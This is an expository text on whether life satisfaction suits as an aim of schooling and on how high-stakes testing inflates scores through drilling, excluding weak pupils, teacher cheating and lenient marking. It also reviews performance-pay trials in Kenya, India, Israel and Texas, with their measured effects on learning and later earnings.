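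Having a partner is one of the strongest predictors of life satisfaction among British adults, with a coefficient of 0.12 in a study by Layard and colleagues. But in their analysis of changes in the same people between ages 26 and 34, gaining a partner had a coefficient of only 0.01. Satisfied people may be more likely to find partners, or the benefit may be brief. It would therefore be a mistake to count the full 0.12 as an effect of marriage.

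### Objections to using happiness as the goal

Ratings of life satisfaction can miss a real loss when people have got used to it. Someone who left school early with few qualifications may be disappointed at 18 but rate their life eight out of ten at 34, having stopped thinking about the careers they missed. Arguably a measure of welfare should record that recovery, since recovering from disappointment is part of how a life goes, but this argument does not cover a person who never learned that other careers existed and so had no disappointment to recover from.

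Adaptation is also far from complete. Flèche and colleagues found that childhood emotional health predicted life satisfaction as well at 50 as at 33. Clark and colleagues think many countries have become richer without becoming more satisfied because people compare their incomes with those of others. If they are right, a general rise in income adds little to satisfaction more because of this comparison than because people get used to being richer.

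Two equally contented people may also give different numbers. These differences cancel out in large groups if they are random, but not if education changes how people answer. A graduate who compares life with that of successful friends, or who thinks a ten should be reserved for perfection, may give a seven where someone else would give an eight. Schooling could then improve lives without raising the ratings. Layard and colleagues mention that cognitive skill may change how people work out their answer, and say that this is difficult to test.

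Comparing the same people's answers over time removes the effect of constant habits, such as answering cautiously. When Layard and colleagues did this, changes in emotional health (coefficient 0.11) and self-rated health (0.09) still went with changes in life satisfaction. They also point to research that links the ratings to physiological measures and later behaviour. Clark and colleagues report that in European elections since the 1970s, life satisfaction predicted the governing parties' share of the vote better than economic growth, unemployment or inflation did. The ratings are therefore informative, although none of these checks rules out that schooling changes how people use the scale.

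The last objection is that happiness is not the purpose of education, or not the whole purpose. Learning about a distant famine may make a pupil less cheerful even as it improves their education. Brighouse and colleagues include democratic competence and regarding others as moral equals among the things schools should build, and these may do little for the pupil's own satisfaction. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, begin with Thomas Jefferson's view that human life and happiness are the only legitimate object of good government.

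Clark and colleagues defend life satisfaction as a "democratic criterion" because it lets people judge their own lives, rather than having researchers decide how much enjoyment or meaning should count. Someone who values knowledge or independence can take it into account when choosing a number. The benefit a fair-minded voter brings to other people will not appear in the voter's own rating, but researchers can look for it in those people's ratings, as Clark and colleagues do with crime. Neither set of ratings can measure any value that understanding the world has beyond making people more satisfied. A government that values such understanding for its own sake can still use the surveys to learn how its schools affect pupils' happiness, and then decide how much unhappiness the extra learning is worth.

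## Second tests and school records: what happens to scores under pressure

Most of the scores that predicted adult earnings came from tests that did not affect teachers' pay or jobs. When teachers' pay or jobs do depend on a test, scores may rise because pupils learn more or because staff find easier ways to raise scores. Researchers can often tell which by giving pupils another test.

### How an audit test works

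An audit test covers the same domain as the high-stakes test but has no consequences for anyone. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, including one their teachers never prepared them for. If they have only practised the kinds of question that usually appear on the high-stakes test, their scores on the audit test should hardly change.

Suppose scores rise by 0.40 SD on the high-stakes test and by 0.15 SD on the audit test. The simplest estimate of score inflation is the difference, 0.25 SD. That estimate is too high if the audit test gives more weight to parts of the subject in which pupils improved less. If learning that raises the high-stakes score by 1 SD normally raises the audit score by only 0.75 SD, the audit gain represents 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20 SD of learning, and the remaining 0.20 SD of the high-stakes gain is inflation.

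Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result. Their audit scores will then be too low, but the gain will still be about right unless their effort changes between the two dates.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor American city they had promised not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the paper. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. Scores on both tests are in school years and months, so 3.7 is the national average for a third-grader in spring.

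In 1986 the typical school scored 4.25 in maths on Test C. The next year it scored 3.7 on the unfamiliar Test B, partly because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 the score on Test B had risen to 4.3. That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the typical school scored 3.7 after an adjustment to make the two national samples comparable. Its pupils therefore appeared about six months further ahead on Test B, the test that counted. The typical school had also scored 3.7 on Test B when that test was new, which suggests that most of the later rise was inflation.

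About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. The table shows the national percentile of the median pupil on each.

| Subject | Test B, the district's own | Test C, the audit test |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 67 | 51 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 |

To check whether pupils try less when a test has no consequences, the researchers gave about 135 pupils from other schools in the study a version of Test B with different questions, a few weeks after the official test. Their scores were within a month of their official ones. The researchers also wrote a maths test with open-ended questions. Even after the researchers used results from other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty, pupils scored seven months lower on it than on Test B.

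The evidence of inflation is much weaker in reading, where the typical school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. The results also cover only one grade in one district.

### Texas

In the 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass a state test to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which had no consequences for pupils or staff.

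Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national assessment they rose by only 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for others, similar to the gains in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade maths, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on the national assessment between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than pupils elsewhere. Some of the improvement in maths was therefore probably real, although the gains on the state test were larger.

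The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white students. On the national assessment, white fourth-graders scored about one standard deviation above black fourth-graders in reading in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the state test the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have drilled the most for the state test. They add that the test was too easy for some pupils, who could not raise their scores further while others caught up.

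The researchers also gave three other tests of maths and science to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, but hardly at all with their averages on the state maths test. Among individual pupils, however, scores on the state maths test correlated at nearly 0.5 with scores on each of the others. This pattern could arise if pupils within a school all got much the same drill while schools differed greatly in how much they gave. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

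A few months earlier, another report from the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas for its results on the national assessment. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent contradiction. The earlier report compared states after allowing for differences between their pupils, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the gains on the state test were believable. Texas schools could therefore be better than most and still have inflated scores on the state test.

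### Chicago

Chicago attached consequences for pupils and staff to its tests in the 1996–97 school year. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the test. The city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national average in reading, and it could dismiss or reassign the staff if results did not improve.

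*Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005) finds that scores on the test that counted under Chicago's new policy rose sharply after the policy began, compared with both the city's own past and other Midwestern cities. An earlier draft with the same title (Jacob, 2002) puts the effect at about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. Chicago's pupils also took a state test that did not count under the policy, and the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on that test.

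Chicago's scores on the state test were already rising before 1996 and continued to rise afterwards. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob points out that pupils improved by roughly the same amount on both tests over the whole decade. The policy appears to have had no effect on the state scores only if one assumes that they would have kept rising at the same rate without it. If they would have levelled off, some of the gain was real learning.

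The two tests also differed in content, as the city's had more straightforward arithmetic and the state's put more of its calculations into word problems. Pupils may have tried harder on the city's test once they could be held back for failing it, and less hard on the state's. Score inflation therefore may not explain the whole gap between the two tests.

### Drilling predictable questions

Answers to individual questions give a better picture of what pupils learned. Chicago used the same version of its test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare answers to identical maths questions before and after the policy. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on arithmetic and basic number concepts, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and solving problems. The gain was nearly 6 points for calculations with fractions and close to zero for multi-step word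 problems.

Basic skills made up much of the test and are probably easier to teach quickly. Jacob objects to dismissing such gains, because a child who can now add fractions has learned something useful even if other tests don't show it. The gain misleads people who take the total score as evidence about all of mathematics. If pay depends more on solving unfamiliar problems than on arithmetic, each point gained by teaching basic skills will also add less to income than past data suggest.

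In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question. However, they gained almost 7 points on the last fifth of the test and under 4 on the first fifth, which suggests that they concentrated for longer. More pupils also answered every question, but Jacob calculates that lucky guesses could explain at most 10 to 15 per cent of the rise in scores.

Strong pressure does not always produce such a lopsided pattern. The state decides whether Boston's charter schools can stay open based partly on their test results. *Teaching to the Student* (Cohodes, 2016) used admission lotteries to check whether these schools' pupils did better only on the most predictable parts of the state test. The table shows the effect of each year at a charter middle school on maths scores, in SD.

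| Part of the maths test | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that rarely appear | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Topics that often appear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Questions with longer written answers | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

In grades six and seven, the charter pupils' advantage was larger on rare topics. They gained about as much in eighth-grade science as in maths, although science did not count towards the federal rating at the time. In English, the exceptions were rare topics in grade eight and longer answers in grade six, where the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

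Cohodes compares charter schools with the other schools that applicants attended, so the comparison would not reveal drilling if both drilled equally hard. It is also not a full audit, because all the questions came from the same state test. Other lottery research found that Boston's charter high schools raised scores on the SAT, the college entrance test, by about as much as on the state exam. The state does not judge schools by the SAT, although schools that want to send pupils to college have a reason to prepare them for it. Urban charter schools in Massachusetts also seem to increase college attendance, so much of their score gain is probably real.

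### Neglecting other subjects

In Chicago, gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large as gains in science and social studies, which did not count under the policy. Scores in science and social studies still rose, so schools do not seem to have abandoned them. But pupils with low earlier scores gained less in these subjects than their classmates, perhaps because their teachers moved time to reading and maths.

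Teachers elsewhere have reported shifting time in this way. Kentucky tested maths and science in different grades, and in a survey that Jacob cites, primary teachers said they spent more time on whichever subject the state tested in their grade. Nichols and Berliner (2005), in *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*, collected hundreds of news reports, including accounts of teachers who dropped art, creative writing and practical work. The collection shows the variety of things schools do under pressure but not how common they are, because newspapers rarely cover schools that are teaching normally.

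More time for tested subjects is not necessarily bad for pupils, since a child who cannot read will struggle in history too. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, a review of a later book by Koretz, also raises the question of what teachers might leave out if no test guided them. Lost learning is easiest to miss in subjects that have no test. Researchers can use Chicago's science scores to check what happened in science, but no similar record exists for music.

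### Favouring pupils near the pass mark

Many governments judge a school by the share of its pupils who pass. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a teacher has time to raise one pupil's score by ten points. Helping a pupil who would otherwise score 55 raises the school's pass rate, but helping one who would otherwise score 30 or 80 does not.

The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 made pass rates the basis for judging schools. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002 with those who had taken it a year earlier, when less depended on it, matching pupils by third-grade scores. Pupils with middling third-grade scores did better under the new law. The lowest-scoring fifth showed little or no gain, and may have done worse than expected in maths.

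Teachers may have found the weakest pupils harder to help, rather than choosing to neglect them. But Jacob finds a similar effect under the city's earlier policy, when pupils who had scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles nationally gained more than classmates below or above that range. The differences between schools were larger than those between pupils in the same school, though, so much of the response probably involved whole schools.

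A test's design can strengthen this incentive. Riehl and Welch (2022), in *Accountability, test prep incentives, and the design of math and English exams*, examined tests from six states and found that maths tests usually measured ability near the pass mark more precisely than English tests. Preparation was therefore more likely to turn a fail into a pass in maths, which may help explain why accountability often has larger effects on maths scores than on English scores.

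By contrast, Cohodes finds no sign that Boston's charter schools concentrated on pupils near the pass mark, and the pupils who arrived with the weakest preparation gained most.

### Keeping weak pupils out of the results

A school can raise its average score without teaching its pupils any more, by leaving out low scorers. Suppose a class of 25 has an average of 500 on a test with an SD of 100, and two of its pupils score 350. Without those two, the average is 513. That rise of 0.13 SD is about what a year with a teacher one SD better than average adds to pupils' maths scores.

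If pupils with disabilities are exempt, schools can legally keep low scores out of their results by placing more pupils in special education. In Jacob's Chicago data, the share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6 per cent before the policy to 13.9 per cent afterwards. Some of these pupils still took the test, but their scores did not count. Jacob estimates that the increase explains only a small fraction of the city's test score gains.

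Other economists found similar behaviour in Florida and Texas. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler showed that after Florida introduced its state test, schools became more likely to classify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled, especially schools with many poor families. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback found that Texas schools exempted more pupils when this could improve their official rating, though they describe the amount of manipulation as moderate.

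The effect of special education on pupils depends on whether they needed it. A child with an unnoticed disability may get suitable teaching, while one without a disability may get easier work for years. Other ways of keeping weak pupils' scores from counting offer the child no possible benefit. Nichols and Berliner describe a Texas administrator who gave weak pupils false identity numbers, and a school in Tampa that wrote to a struggling pupil encouraging him to drop out.

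### Changing answers

In 2003, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published a method for finding teachers who cheat. They applied it to Chicago test papers from the 1990s, looking for two kinds of evidence in each class.

One sign of teacher cheating was an unusual pattern of scores over time. If a teacher changes pupils' answers, the pupils' scores jump that year and then fall or grow very little the next, because the pupils never learned the material.

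The other was an unusual pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt searched for:

- runs of identical answers that many pupils in the class shared but were unlikely to have chosen independently
- answers that were unusually similar across the class throughout the test
- similarity that was much stronger on some questions than on others
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with pupils elsewhere who had the same total score

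In one class Levitt has described, 15 of 22 pupils gave the same six correct answers in a row. If each pupil had a 40 per cent chance of getting each question right, only about one pupil in 240 would get all six (0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004). A teacher who wants to change many papers quickly might well fill in the same block of answers on each.

Neither kind of evidence is convincing by itself, because a class may share correct answers after its teacher explained a topic well, and its scores may jump by luck. Jacob and Levitt therefore asked how often the two occurred together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 classes show a jump followed by a fall, and that 3 per cent of the other 9,000 have suspicious answers, presumably by chance. At the same rate, 30 of the 1,000 would have suspicious answers. If 230 do, staff probably cheated in about 200 of them, or 2 per cent of all classes.

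Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes with both unusually large score gains and suspicious answer patterns. They estimated that staff cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's primary classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher because their method misses subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time. In 2002 the city let them choose about 120 classes to retest under strict supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a grade level on average. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept their gains, which suggests that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching.

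Cheating in Chicago increased after the city raised the stakes of its tests, but it accounts for very little of the overall rise in scores. Even if staff in 5 per cent of classes added one standard deviation to each of their pupils' scores, the city's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations.

In Atlanta, cheating was much more widespread. State officials noticed that an unusual number of wrong answers on the 2009 tests had been erased and replaced with right ones. In 2011 investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and named 178 teachers, principals and other staff.

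### Are stakes or lax security to blame?

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that lax test security causes the score inflation that researchers blame on high stakes. His main evidence comes from John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia who reported in 1987 that primary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. According to Phelps, all but one of the tests in Cannell's reports had no official consequences. But school districts gave the tests themselves, could look at the questions beforehand, often reused the same version for years, and sometimes marked the tests too.

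Phelps also objects that researchers use "high-stakes" too loosely, sometimes applying it to any test whose results appear in the newspapers. He would keep it for tests that affect, for example, a pupil's diploma or a teacher's job. This is fair as to official penalties, but superintendents published the scores as evidence of their own success, so they still had a reason to want high ones. Cannell's findings show that public comparison can be enough to turn a measure into a target.

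Motive and opportunity can both affect cheating. A teacher who gains nothing from higher scores has little reason to cheat, and one who wants to cheat may not be able to if someone else keeps and marks the papers. Some of the Lake Wobegon effect may have involved neither cheating nor drill. If pupils across the country improve, most states can truthfully report scores above a national average that a publisher calculated seven years earlier.

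Better security would not prevent all inflation. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, pupils did equally well on a new version of Test B that the researchers administered. Teachers could not have leaked its questions or altered pupils' answers, yet maths results were still much higher than on Test C. Teachers had probably prepared pupils for Test B's style and content in ordinary lessons, which is legal and which test security cannot prevent.

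### What happened to the pupils

An inflated score can mislead a ministry without harming the child who received it. To find out whether it does harm the child, researchers have to follow pupils whose scores were wrong.

Tim Sass and two colleagues at Georgia State University studied the later results of Atlanta pupils whose 2009 test papers had many suspicious corrections. These pupils did worse in reading and English than similar pupils, by about a quarter to a half of what a middle-school pupil normally learns in a year. The researchers found no clear effect on maths and little effect on attendance or behaviour. A likely reason is that pupils with false passes did not get extra help. But schools where staff cheated may also have taught less well, and the study cannot entirely separate the two.

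High school pupils in New York must pass state exams to graduate, and for years teachers marked the papers of pupils at their own school. Thomas Dee and three colleagues drew a smooth curve through the scores away from the pass mark to estimate how many pupils should have received each score near it. They found far too few scores just below the pass mark and far too many just above it. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers lifted about 40 per cent of the scores that fell just short.

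The state then stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and the city later moved the marking to other schools. The manipulation disappeared, so Dee and his colleagues could compare borderline pupils before and after the change. A falsely raised score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses.

The New York teachers who raised scores were probably trying to help their pupils rather than seeking rewards for themselves. They had been doing it before federal accountability began, and new incentives for teachers and schools made little difference. The manipulation stopped when the marking rules changed, even though pupils still needed to pass, which supports Phelps's view that security matters.

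Swedish teachers also mark their own pupils' national maths tests, taken at about 16. Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found more scores than expected just above the grade boundaries. Pupils whose teachers had lifted them over a boundary got better grades in later courses and were more likely to finish upper secondary school and start university. They were also less likely to become teenage parents, and they earned more at 23. The extra points did not reflect more knowledge of maths, but Diamond and Persson think the better grade encouraged pupils, and perhaps their later teachers, to work harder.

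### Why a false score can help or harm

A test score can qualify a pupil for a course or a diploma. Teachers also use scores to see who needs help, and pupils use them to see how they are doing. A falsely high score may improve a pupil's chances of admission while giving the pupil and teachers less accurate information.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben both narrowly fail algebra. If the results stand, Anna will leave school without a diploma that would have added £2,000 a year to her income. Ben will repeat the course, pass it, and earn £1,000 a year more because he understands algebra. A teacher who raises both scores to a pass makes Anna £2,000 a year better off and Ben £1,000 a year worse off. The average effect is a gain of £500 a year, so a study that reported only the average would not show Ben's loss.

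Dee and his colleagues interpret their results to mean that a false pass helped pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, but that stronger pupils missed the chance to master the basics they needed for advanced work. In Atlanta the tests covered younger children, who could not use a false pass to get a diploma but could lose extra teaching because of it. Chicago sent pupils who failed to summer school, and Jacob cites evidence that it improved their later results. A Chicago teacher who changed a child's answers to keep them out of summer school could therefore have reduced how much the child learned.

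Some of the Swedish scores may also have been more accurate than they look. Teachers tended to raise the marks of pupils who had done unusually badly on the day. If a pupil who normally scores 66 gets 63 because of a headache, raising the mark to 65 makes it a better guide to what the pupil knows. In Atlanta, staff replaced many wrong answers for children who often did not know the material, so the new scores were much further from the truth.

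Lenient grading may also harm other people, such as an applicant who loses a university place to someone with a more lenient teacher. Sievertsen (2022), in *Assessments in Education*, reports that Swedish grades have risen more in areas where schools compete harder for pupils. It also describes economic models in which lenient grades help a school's weaker pupils at first, because employers cannot tell them from its stronger ones. In these models, employers eventually notice the leniency and trust the school's grades less, so later pupils who deserve good grades get less credit for them.

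## Trials and law changes that attached rewards to scores

An audit test can show that scores are inflated, but not what pupils would have learned if nothing had depended on the scores. To find that out, researchers need to compare similar schools with and without rewards, and the surest way to make the two groups similar is to choose the rewarded schools at random.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

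Kenyan primary teachers had little to gain from teaching well in the late 1990s. Their pay depended mostly on education and experience, dismissal was rare, and about a fifth of them were absent on a typical day. A Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered some of them prizes if their students did well in exams. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial of the scheme in 100 schools that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help. The researchers chose 50 of the schools at random to take part in the scheme.

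In 1998 and 1999 the charity rewarded the schools with the best results in the district exams and those that had improved most. In each winning school, every teacher of grades four to eight received the same prize. Prizes ranged from bed linen worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. Nearly half of the 50 schools could win. The charity assigned a very low score to any pupil who missed the exam. It also wrote its own exam, which did not count towards the prizes.

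| Measure, second year | Effect of the prizes (95 per cent margin) |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 SD (±0.15) |
| District exam, which counted | +0.14 SD (±0.14) |
| Charity's exam, which did not count | −0.02 SD (±0.13) |
| Pupils who sat the district exam | +7 points (±6) |
| Pupils who dropped out | −1 point (±2) |
| Teacher attendance | 0 points (±5) |

Almost two thirds of the rise on the prize formula came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. An absent pupil counted as about 13 marks out of 100, averaged over the subjects, while a typical pupil who sat the exam got 38, a difference of 25 marks. Bringing in an extra 7 per cent of pupils therefore added 0.07 × 25 = 1.8 marks to a school's average. The rest of the rise came from higher scores. About 59 per cent of pupils sat the exam, and they scored 1.7 marks higher because of the prizes, which added 0.59 × 1.7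 = 1.0 mark.

Teachers probably achieved the rest partly through drill. Head teachers in the prize schools reported more exam-preparation sessions, where teachers tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. In the charity's English exam, pupils from these schools did clearly better on the harder multiple-choice questions, but not on questions where they had to write the answer. Three quarters of the teachers said they were setting more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere.

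The schools' advantage on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that the prizes had harmed pupils' wider learning, and they point out that extra exam practice may have helped poor children compete with richer ones who already had it. But secondary school places are limited, so a pupil who wins one through better exam technique takes it from someone else.

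### Bonuses for teachers in India

A larger trial in India had a much more favourable result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 rural government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 of them, teachers could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' progress in maths and language. In another 100, all the teachers received the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point gained in average scores, counting only gains above five points in the first year. A rise of 12 points would have earned a teacher 3,500 rupees that year, when a typical monthly salary was about 8,000.

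Pupils also took science and social studies tests, which did not affect the bonuses. The table shows the gains after two years, averaged over both kinds of bonus.

| Test | Counted towards the bonus | Gain (95 per cent margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | +0.27 SD (±0.11) |
| Language | Yes | +0.17 SD (±0.09) |
| Science | No | +0.11 SD (±0.09) |
| Social studies | No | +0.18 SD (±0.10) |

Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that science and social studies scores improved about as much as one would expect from the pupils' progress in maths and language. Science scores should have fallen if teachers had taken time from science to drill maths. A child who reads better can also learn more from a science textbook. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a bonus is most useful in a similar case, when work on a rewarded skill makes an unrewarded one easier to teach.

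The researchers also looked for signs of drilling in the maths and language tests. About 30 per cent of the questions were "conceptual", meaning that they tested a textbook skill in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both these and the standard exercises. In the second year, their advantage was 3.9 percentage points on questions that were new to the project's tests and 4.3 points on questions that teachers could have seen before. Their advantage was similar on multiple-choice and written-answer questions.

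Teachers were absent as often as before, but they seem to have taught more when they were present. Individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 SD after two years and school-wide bonuses by 0.15 SD. Schools that instead received an extra teacher or a cash grant gained only about 0.08 SD, and the bonuses cost roughly a quarter less than this extra support.

### Why Kenya and India differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons why bonuses might do little harm in India. Many teachers there teach so little that extra effort matters more than how they divide it. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that good teaching may look much like test preparation. The first reason cannot explain the difference between India and Kenya, because Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often.

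Differences between the exams may explain more. A Kenyan pupil who guessed every multiple-choice answer would score about 25, and the average was only 38, so a little exam technique could noticeably raise scores. In India, a professional testing firm designed the questions for the trial, and over half were not multiple-choice, so teachers had fewer shortcuts for raising scores.

The rewards also differed. Kenyan teachers competed for a school-wide prize in a scheme they knew was temporary, so they might have had little reason to start slow work that would only show results in later years. Indian teachers were paid for every point of improvement and expected the scheme to continue. But school-wide bonuses in India also raised scores, so individual pay is not the whole explanation.

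The difference may also be smaller than it looks. The Kenyan estimate for the charity's exam is compatible with a gain of about 0.1 SD, which is what the Indian pupils gained in science. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that exam technique could have helped Indian pupils even in unrewarded subjects, since some questions were multiple-choice. The similar gains on written answers in maths and language weaken this objection.

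Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite randomised trials in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay for teachers did not raise pupils' test scores. None of these results covers the pupils' adult lives.

### Paying pupils to try harder

Rewards can change test scores without changing what teachers do or what pupils know. Uri Gneezy and colleagues gave pupils in the United States and China a test similar to PISA. Just before the test began, they offered some pupils, chosen at random, money for doing well, so no one had time to study. According to Sievertsen, the money raised the scores of the American pupils but not those of the Chinese pupils, who were probably already trying as hard as they could.

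The American pupils therefore knew more than their scores without payment suggested. In this respect a reward can make a score more accurate, the opposite of what one would expect from Goodhart's law. So when scores rise after a government introduces stakes, the rise may reflect more learning, more drill and more effort on the day.

Differences in effort may also distort comparisons between countries. Sievertsen describes research that judged pupils' effort in PISA by whether they skipped questions or contradicted themselves in the accompanying survey. This measure could account for 32 to 38 per cent of the variation in scores between countries. That share may overstate the effect of effort, because a pupil who reads badly will also skip questions and give inconsistent answers.

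### Israeli pupils at 30

Researchers have followed the pupils from one older bonus scheme into work. In December 2000 the Israeli government offered bonuses to English, maths and language teachers in 49 high schools, 48 of which took part. The scheme ranked teachers against colleagues who taught the same subject in the same school, based on how far their classes exceeded the results predicted from the pupils' backgrounds and level of study. Almost half the teachers won awards, which ranged from $1,750 to $7,500. The average high school teacher earned $30,000 a year at the time.

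The government chose schools with weak results in maths or English where no more than 45 per cent of pupils earned the matriculation certificate, which universities require for admission. (The limit was 43 per cent for religious and Arab schools.) But officials used preliminary figures that contained many errors, and 18 schools got into the scheme although their true rate was above the limit. *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run* (Lavy, 2019) compares these 18 with 18 schools that had similar true rates but no such error. The errors had no clear relation to the schools' other characteristics, so which of these schools got into the scheme was close to random.

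Lavy's earlier paper, *Performance Pay and Teachers’ Effort, Productivity, and Grading Ethics*, studied the effects on exam results. Pass rates and average marks rose in English and maths, and the share of pupils who earned the certificate rose by 3.6 percentage points. The later study finds that pupils were 4.8 percentage points more likely to go to university and spent an average of 0.25 more years there. They earned less than the comparison group in their early twenties, when more of them were studying, but 8 to 9 per cent more at ages 28 to 30.

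These estimates compare pupils who left school in 2001 with those who left the same schools a year earlier, so a lasting difference between the two groups of schools would not bias them. Lavy also compared pupils from the two groups of schools who left in 1999, 2000 and 2002, when there were no bonuses. They differed by less than 0.1 years of university, compared with 0.25 years in 2001.

The earnings gain is surprisingly large for a scheme announced about six months before the exams. University alone is unlikely to explain it. If only the extra 4.8 per cent of pupils who went to university benefited, each would have to gain about 170 per cent of average earnings to raise the group's average by 8 per cent. Other pupils must also have earned more, or the estimate is too high. Pupils took more science and more advanced courses, which may have led to better-paid degrees. Pupils from poorer families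 gained less extra schooling than those from richer families, but their earnings rose more, which also suggests that university was not the only reason for the gain.

Israeli scores, like Greek ones, decide who gets into university. Half of each final grade came from exams marked by national examiners who did not know the pupils' names, so generous marking by teachers is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But the study cannot separate the effect of what pupils learned from the effect of the university places their marks earned them, and some of those places may otherwise have gone to pupils elsewhere.

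*The Long Run Effects of a Comprehensive Teacher Performance Pay Program*, by Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk, also reports benefits in adult life. Schools with many disadvantaged pupils in a Southern US state adopted the programme at different times. Pupils who attended these schools after it began went further in education, committed fewer crimes and depended less on government assistance in early adulthood. The programme involved more than paying teachers for results, so the pay may not explain all of these benefits.

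### Texas: one set of rules, opposite effects

The best evidence on a law that attached rewards to scores comes from Texas, whose 1990s rules later became a model for the whole country. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed 887,713 pupils who entered public high schools there between 1995 and 1999.

The state rated each high school mainly on its tenth-graders' pass rates in maths, reading and writing. It calculated these rates separately for white, black, Hispanic and poor pupils, and the lowest rate in any subject and group determined the school's rating. In over 90 per cent of cases this was a maths rate. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. The higher "Recognized" rating required 70 per cent at first and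 80 per cent from 1998.

Newspapers printed the ratings across full pages. A Low-Performing school had to undergo an evaluation that could lead to dismissals or closure, though the state seldom did either. Highly rated schools could receive a bonus of up to $5,000.

The pass rate schools needed rose every year, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's pass rates from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. A school with a predicted rate of 35 per cent and a standard error of 2.5 points had an even chance of avoiding the lowest rating in 1997, when it needed 35 per cent. In 1998 it needed 40 per cent, and its chance was very small.

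A school with several groups of pupils faced a greater risk of the lowest rating, because every group had to reach the standard. For example, a school's white pupils might be certain to reach it, while its black pupils have an 81 per cent chance, its Hispanic pupils 95 per cent and its poor pupils 89 per cent. If these chances are independent, the school has a 68 per cent chance (0.81 × 0.95 × 0.89) of avoiding the lowest rating.

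The researchers then compared pupils who were in a school when it was at risk with similar pupils who were there when it was safe. They counted each pupil under the first high school the pupil attended, so a school could not improve its results in the study by pushing weak pupils out. The table shows the effects of the risk of a Low-Performing rating.

| Outcome | Effect of the risk | Average for all pupils |
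|---|---|---|
| Tenth-grade maths score | +0.05 SD | – |
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +0.8 points | 76% |
| Attended a four-year college | +0.6 points | 28% |
| Bachelor's degree by 25 | +0.4 points | 13% |
| Earnings at 25 | about +1% | $17,700 |

Almost all the benefit went to pupils with low eighth-grade scores. They also completed more maths courses, including courses above the level of the test, and were more likely to finish high school on time, so the schools had done more than prepare them for one exam.

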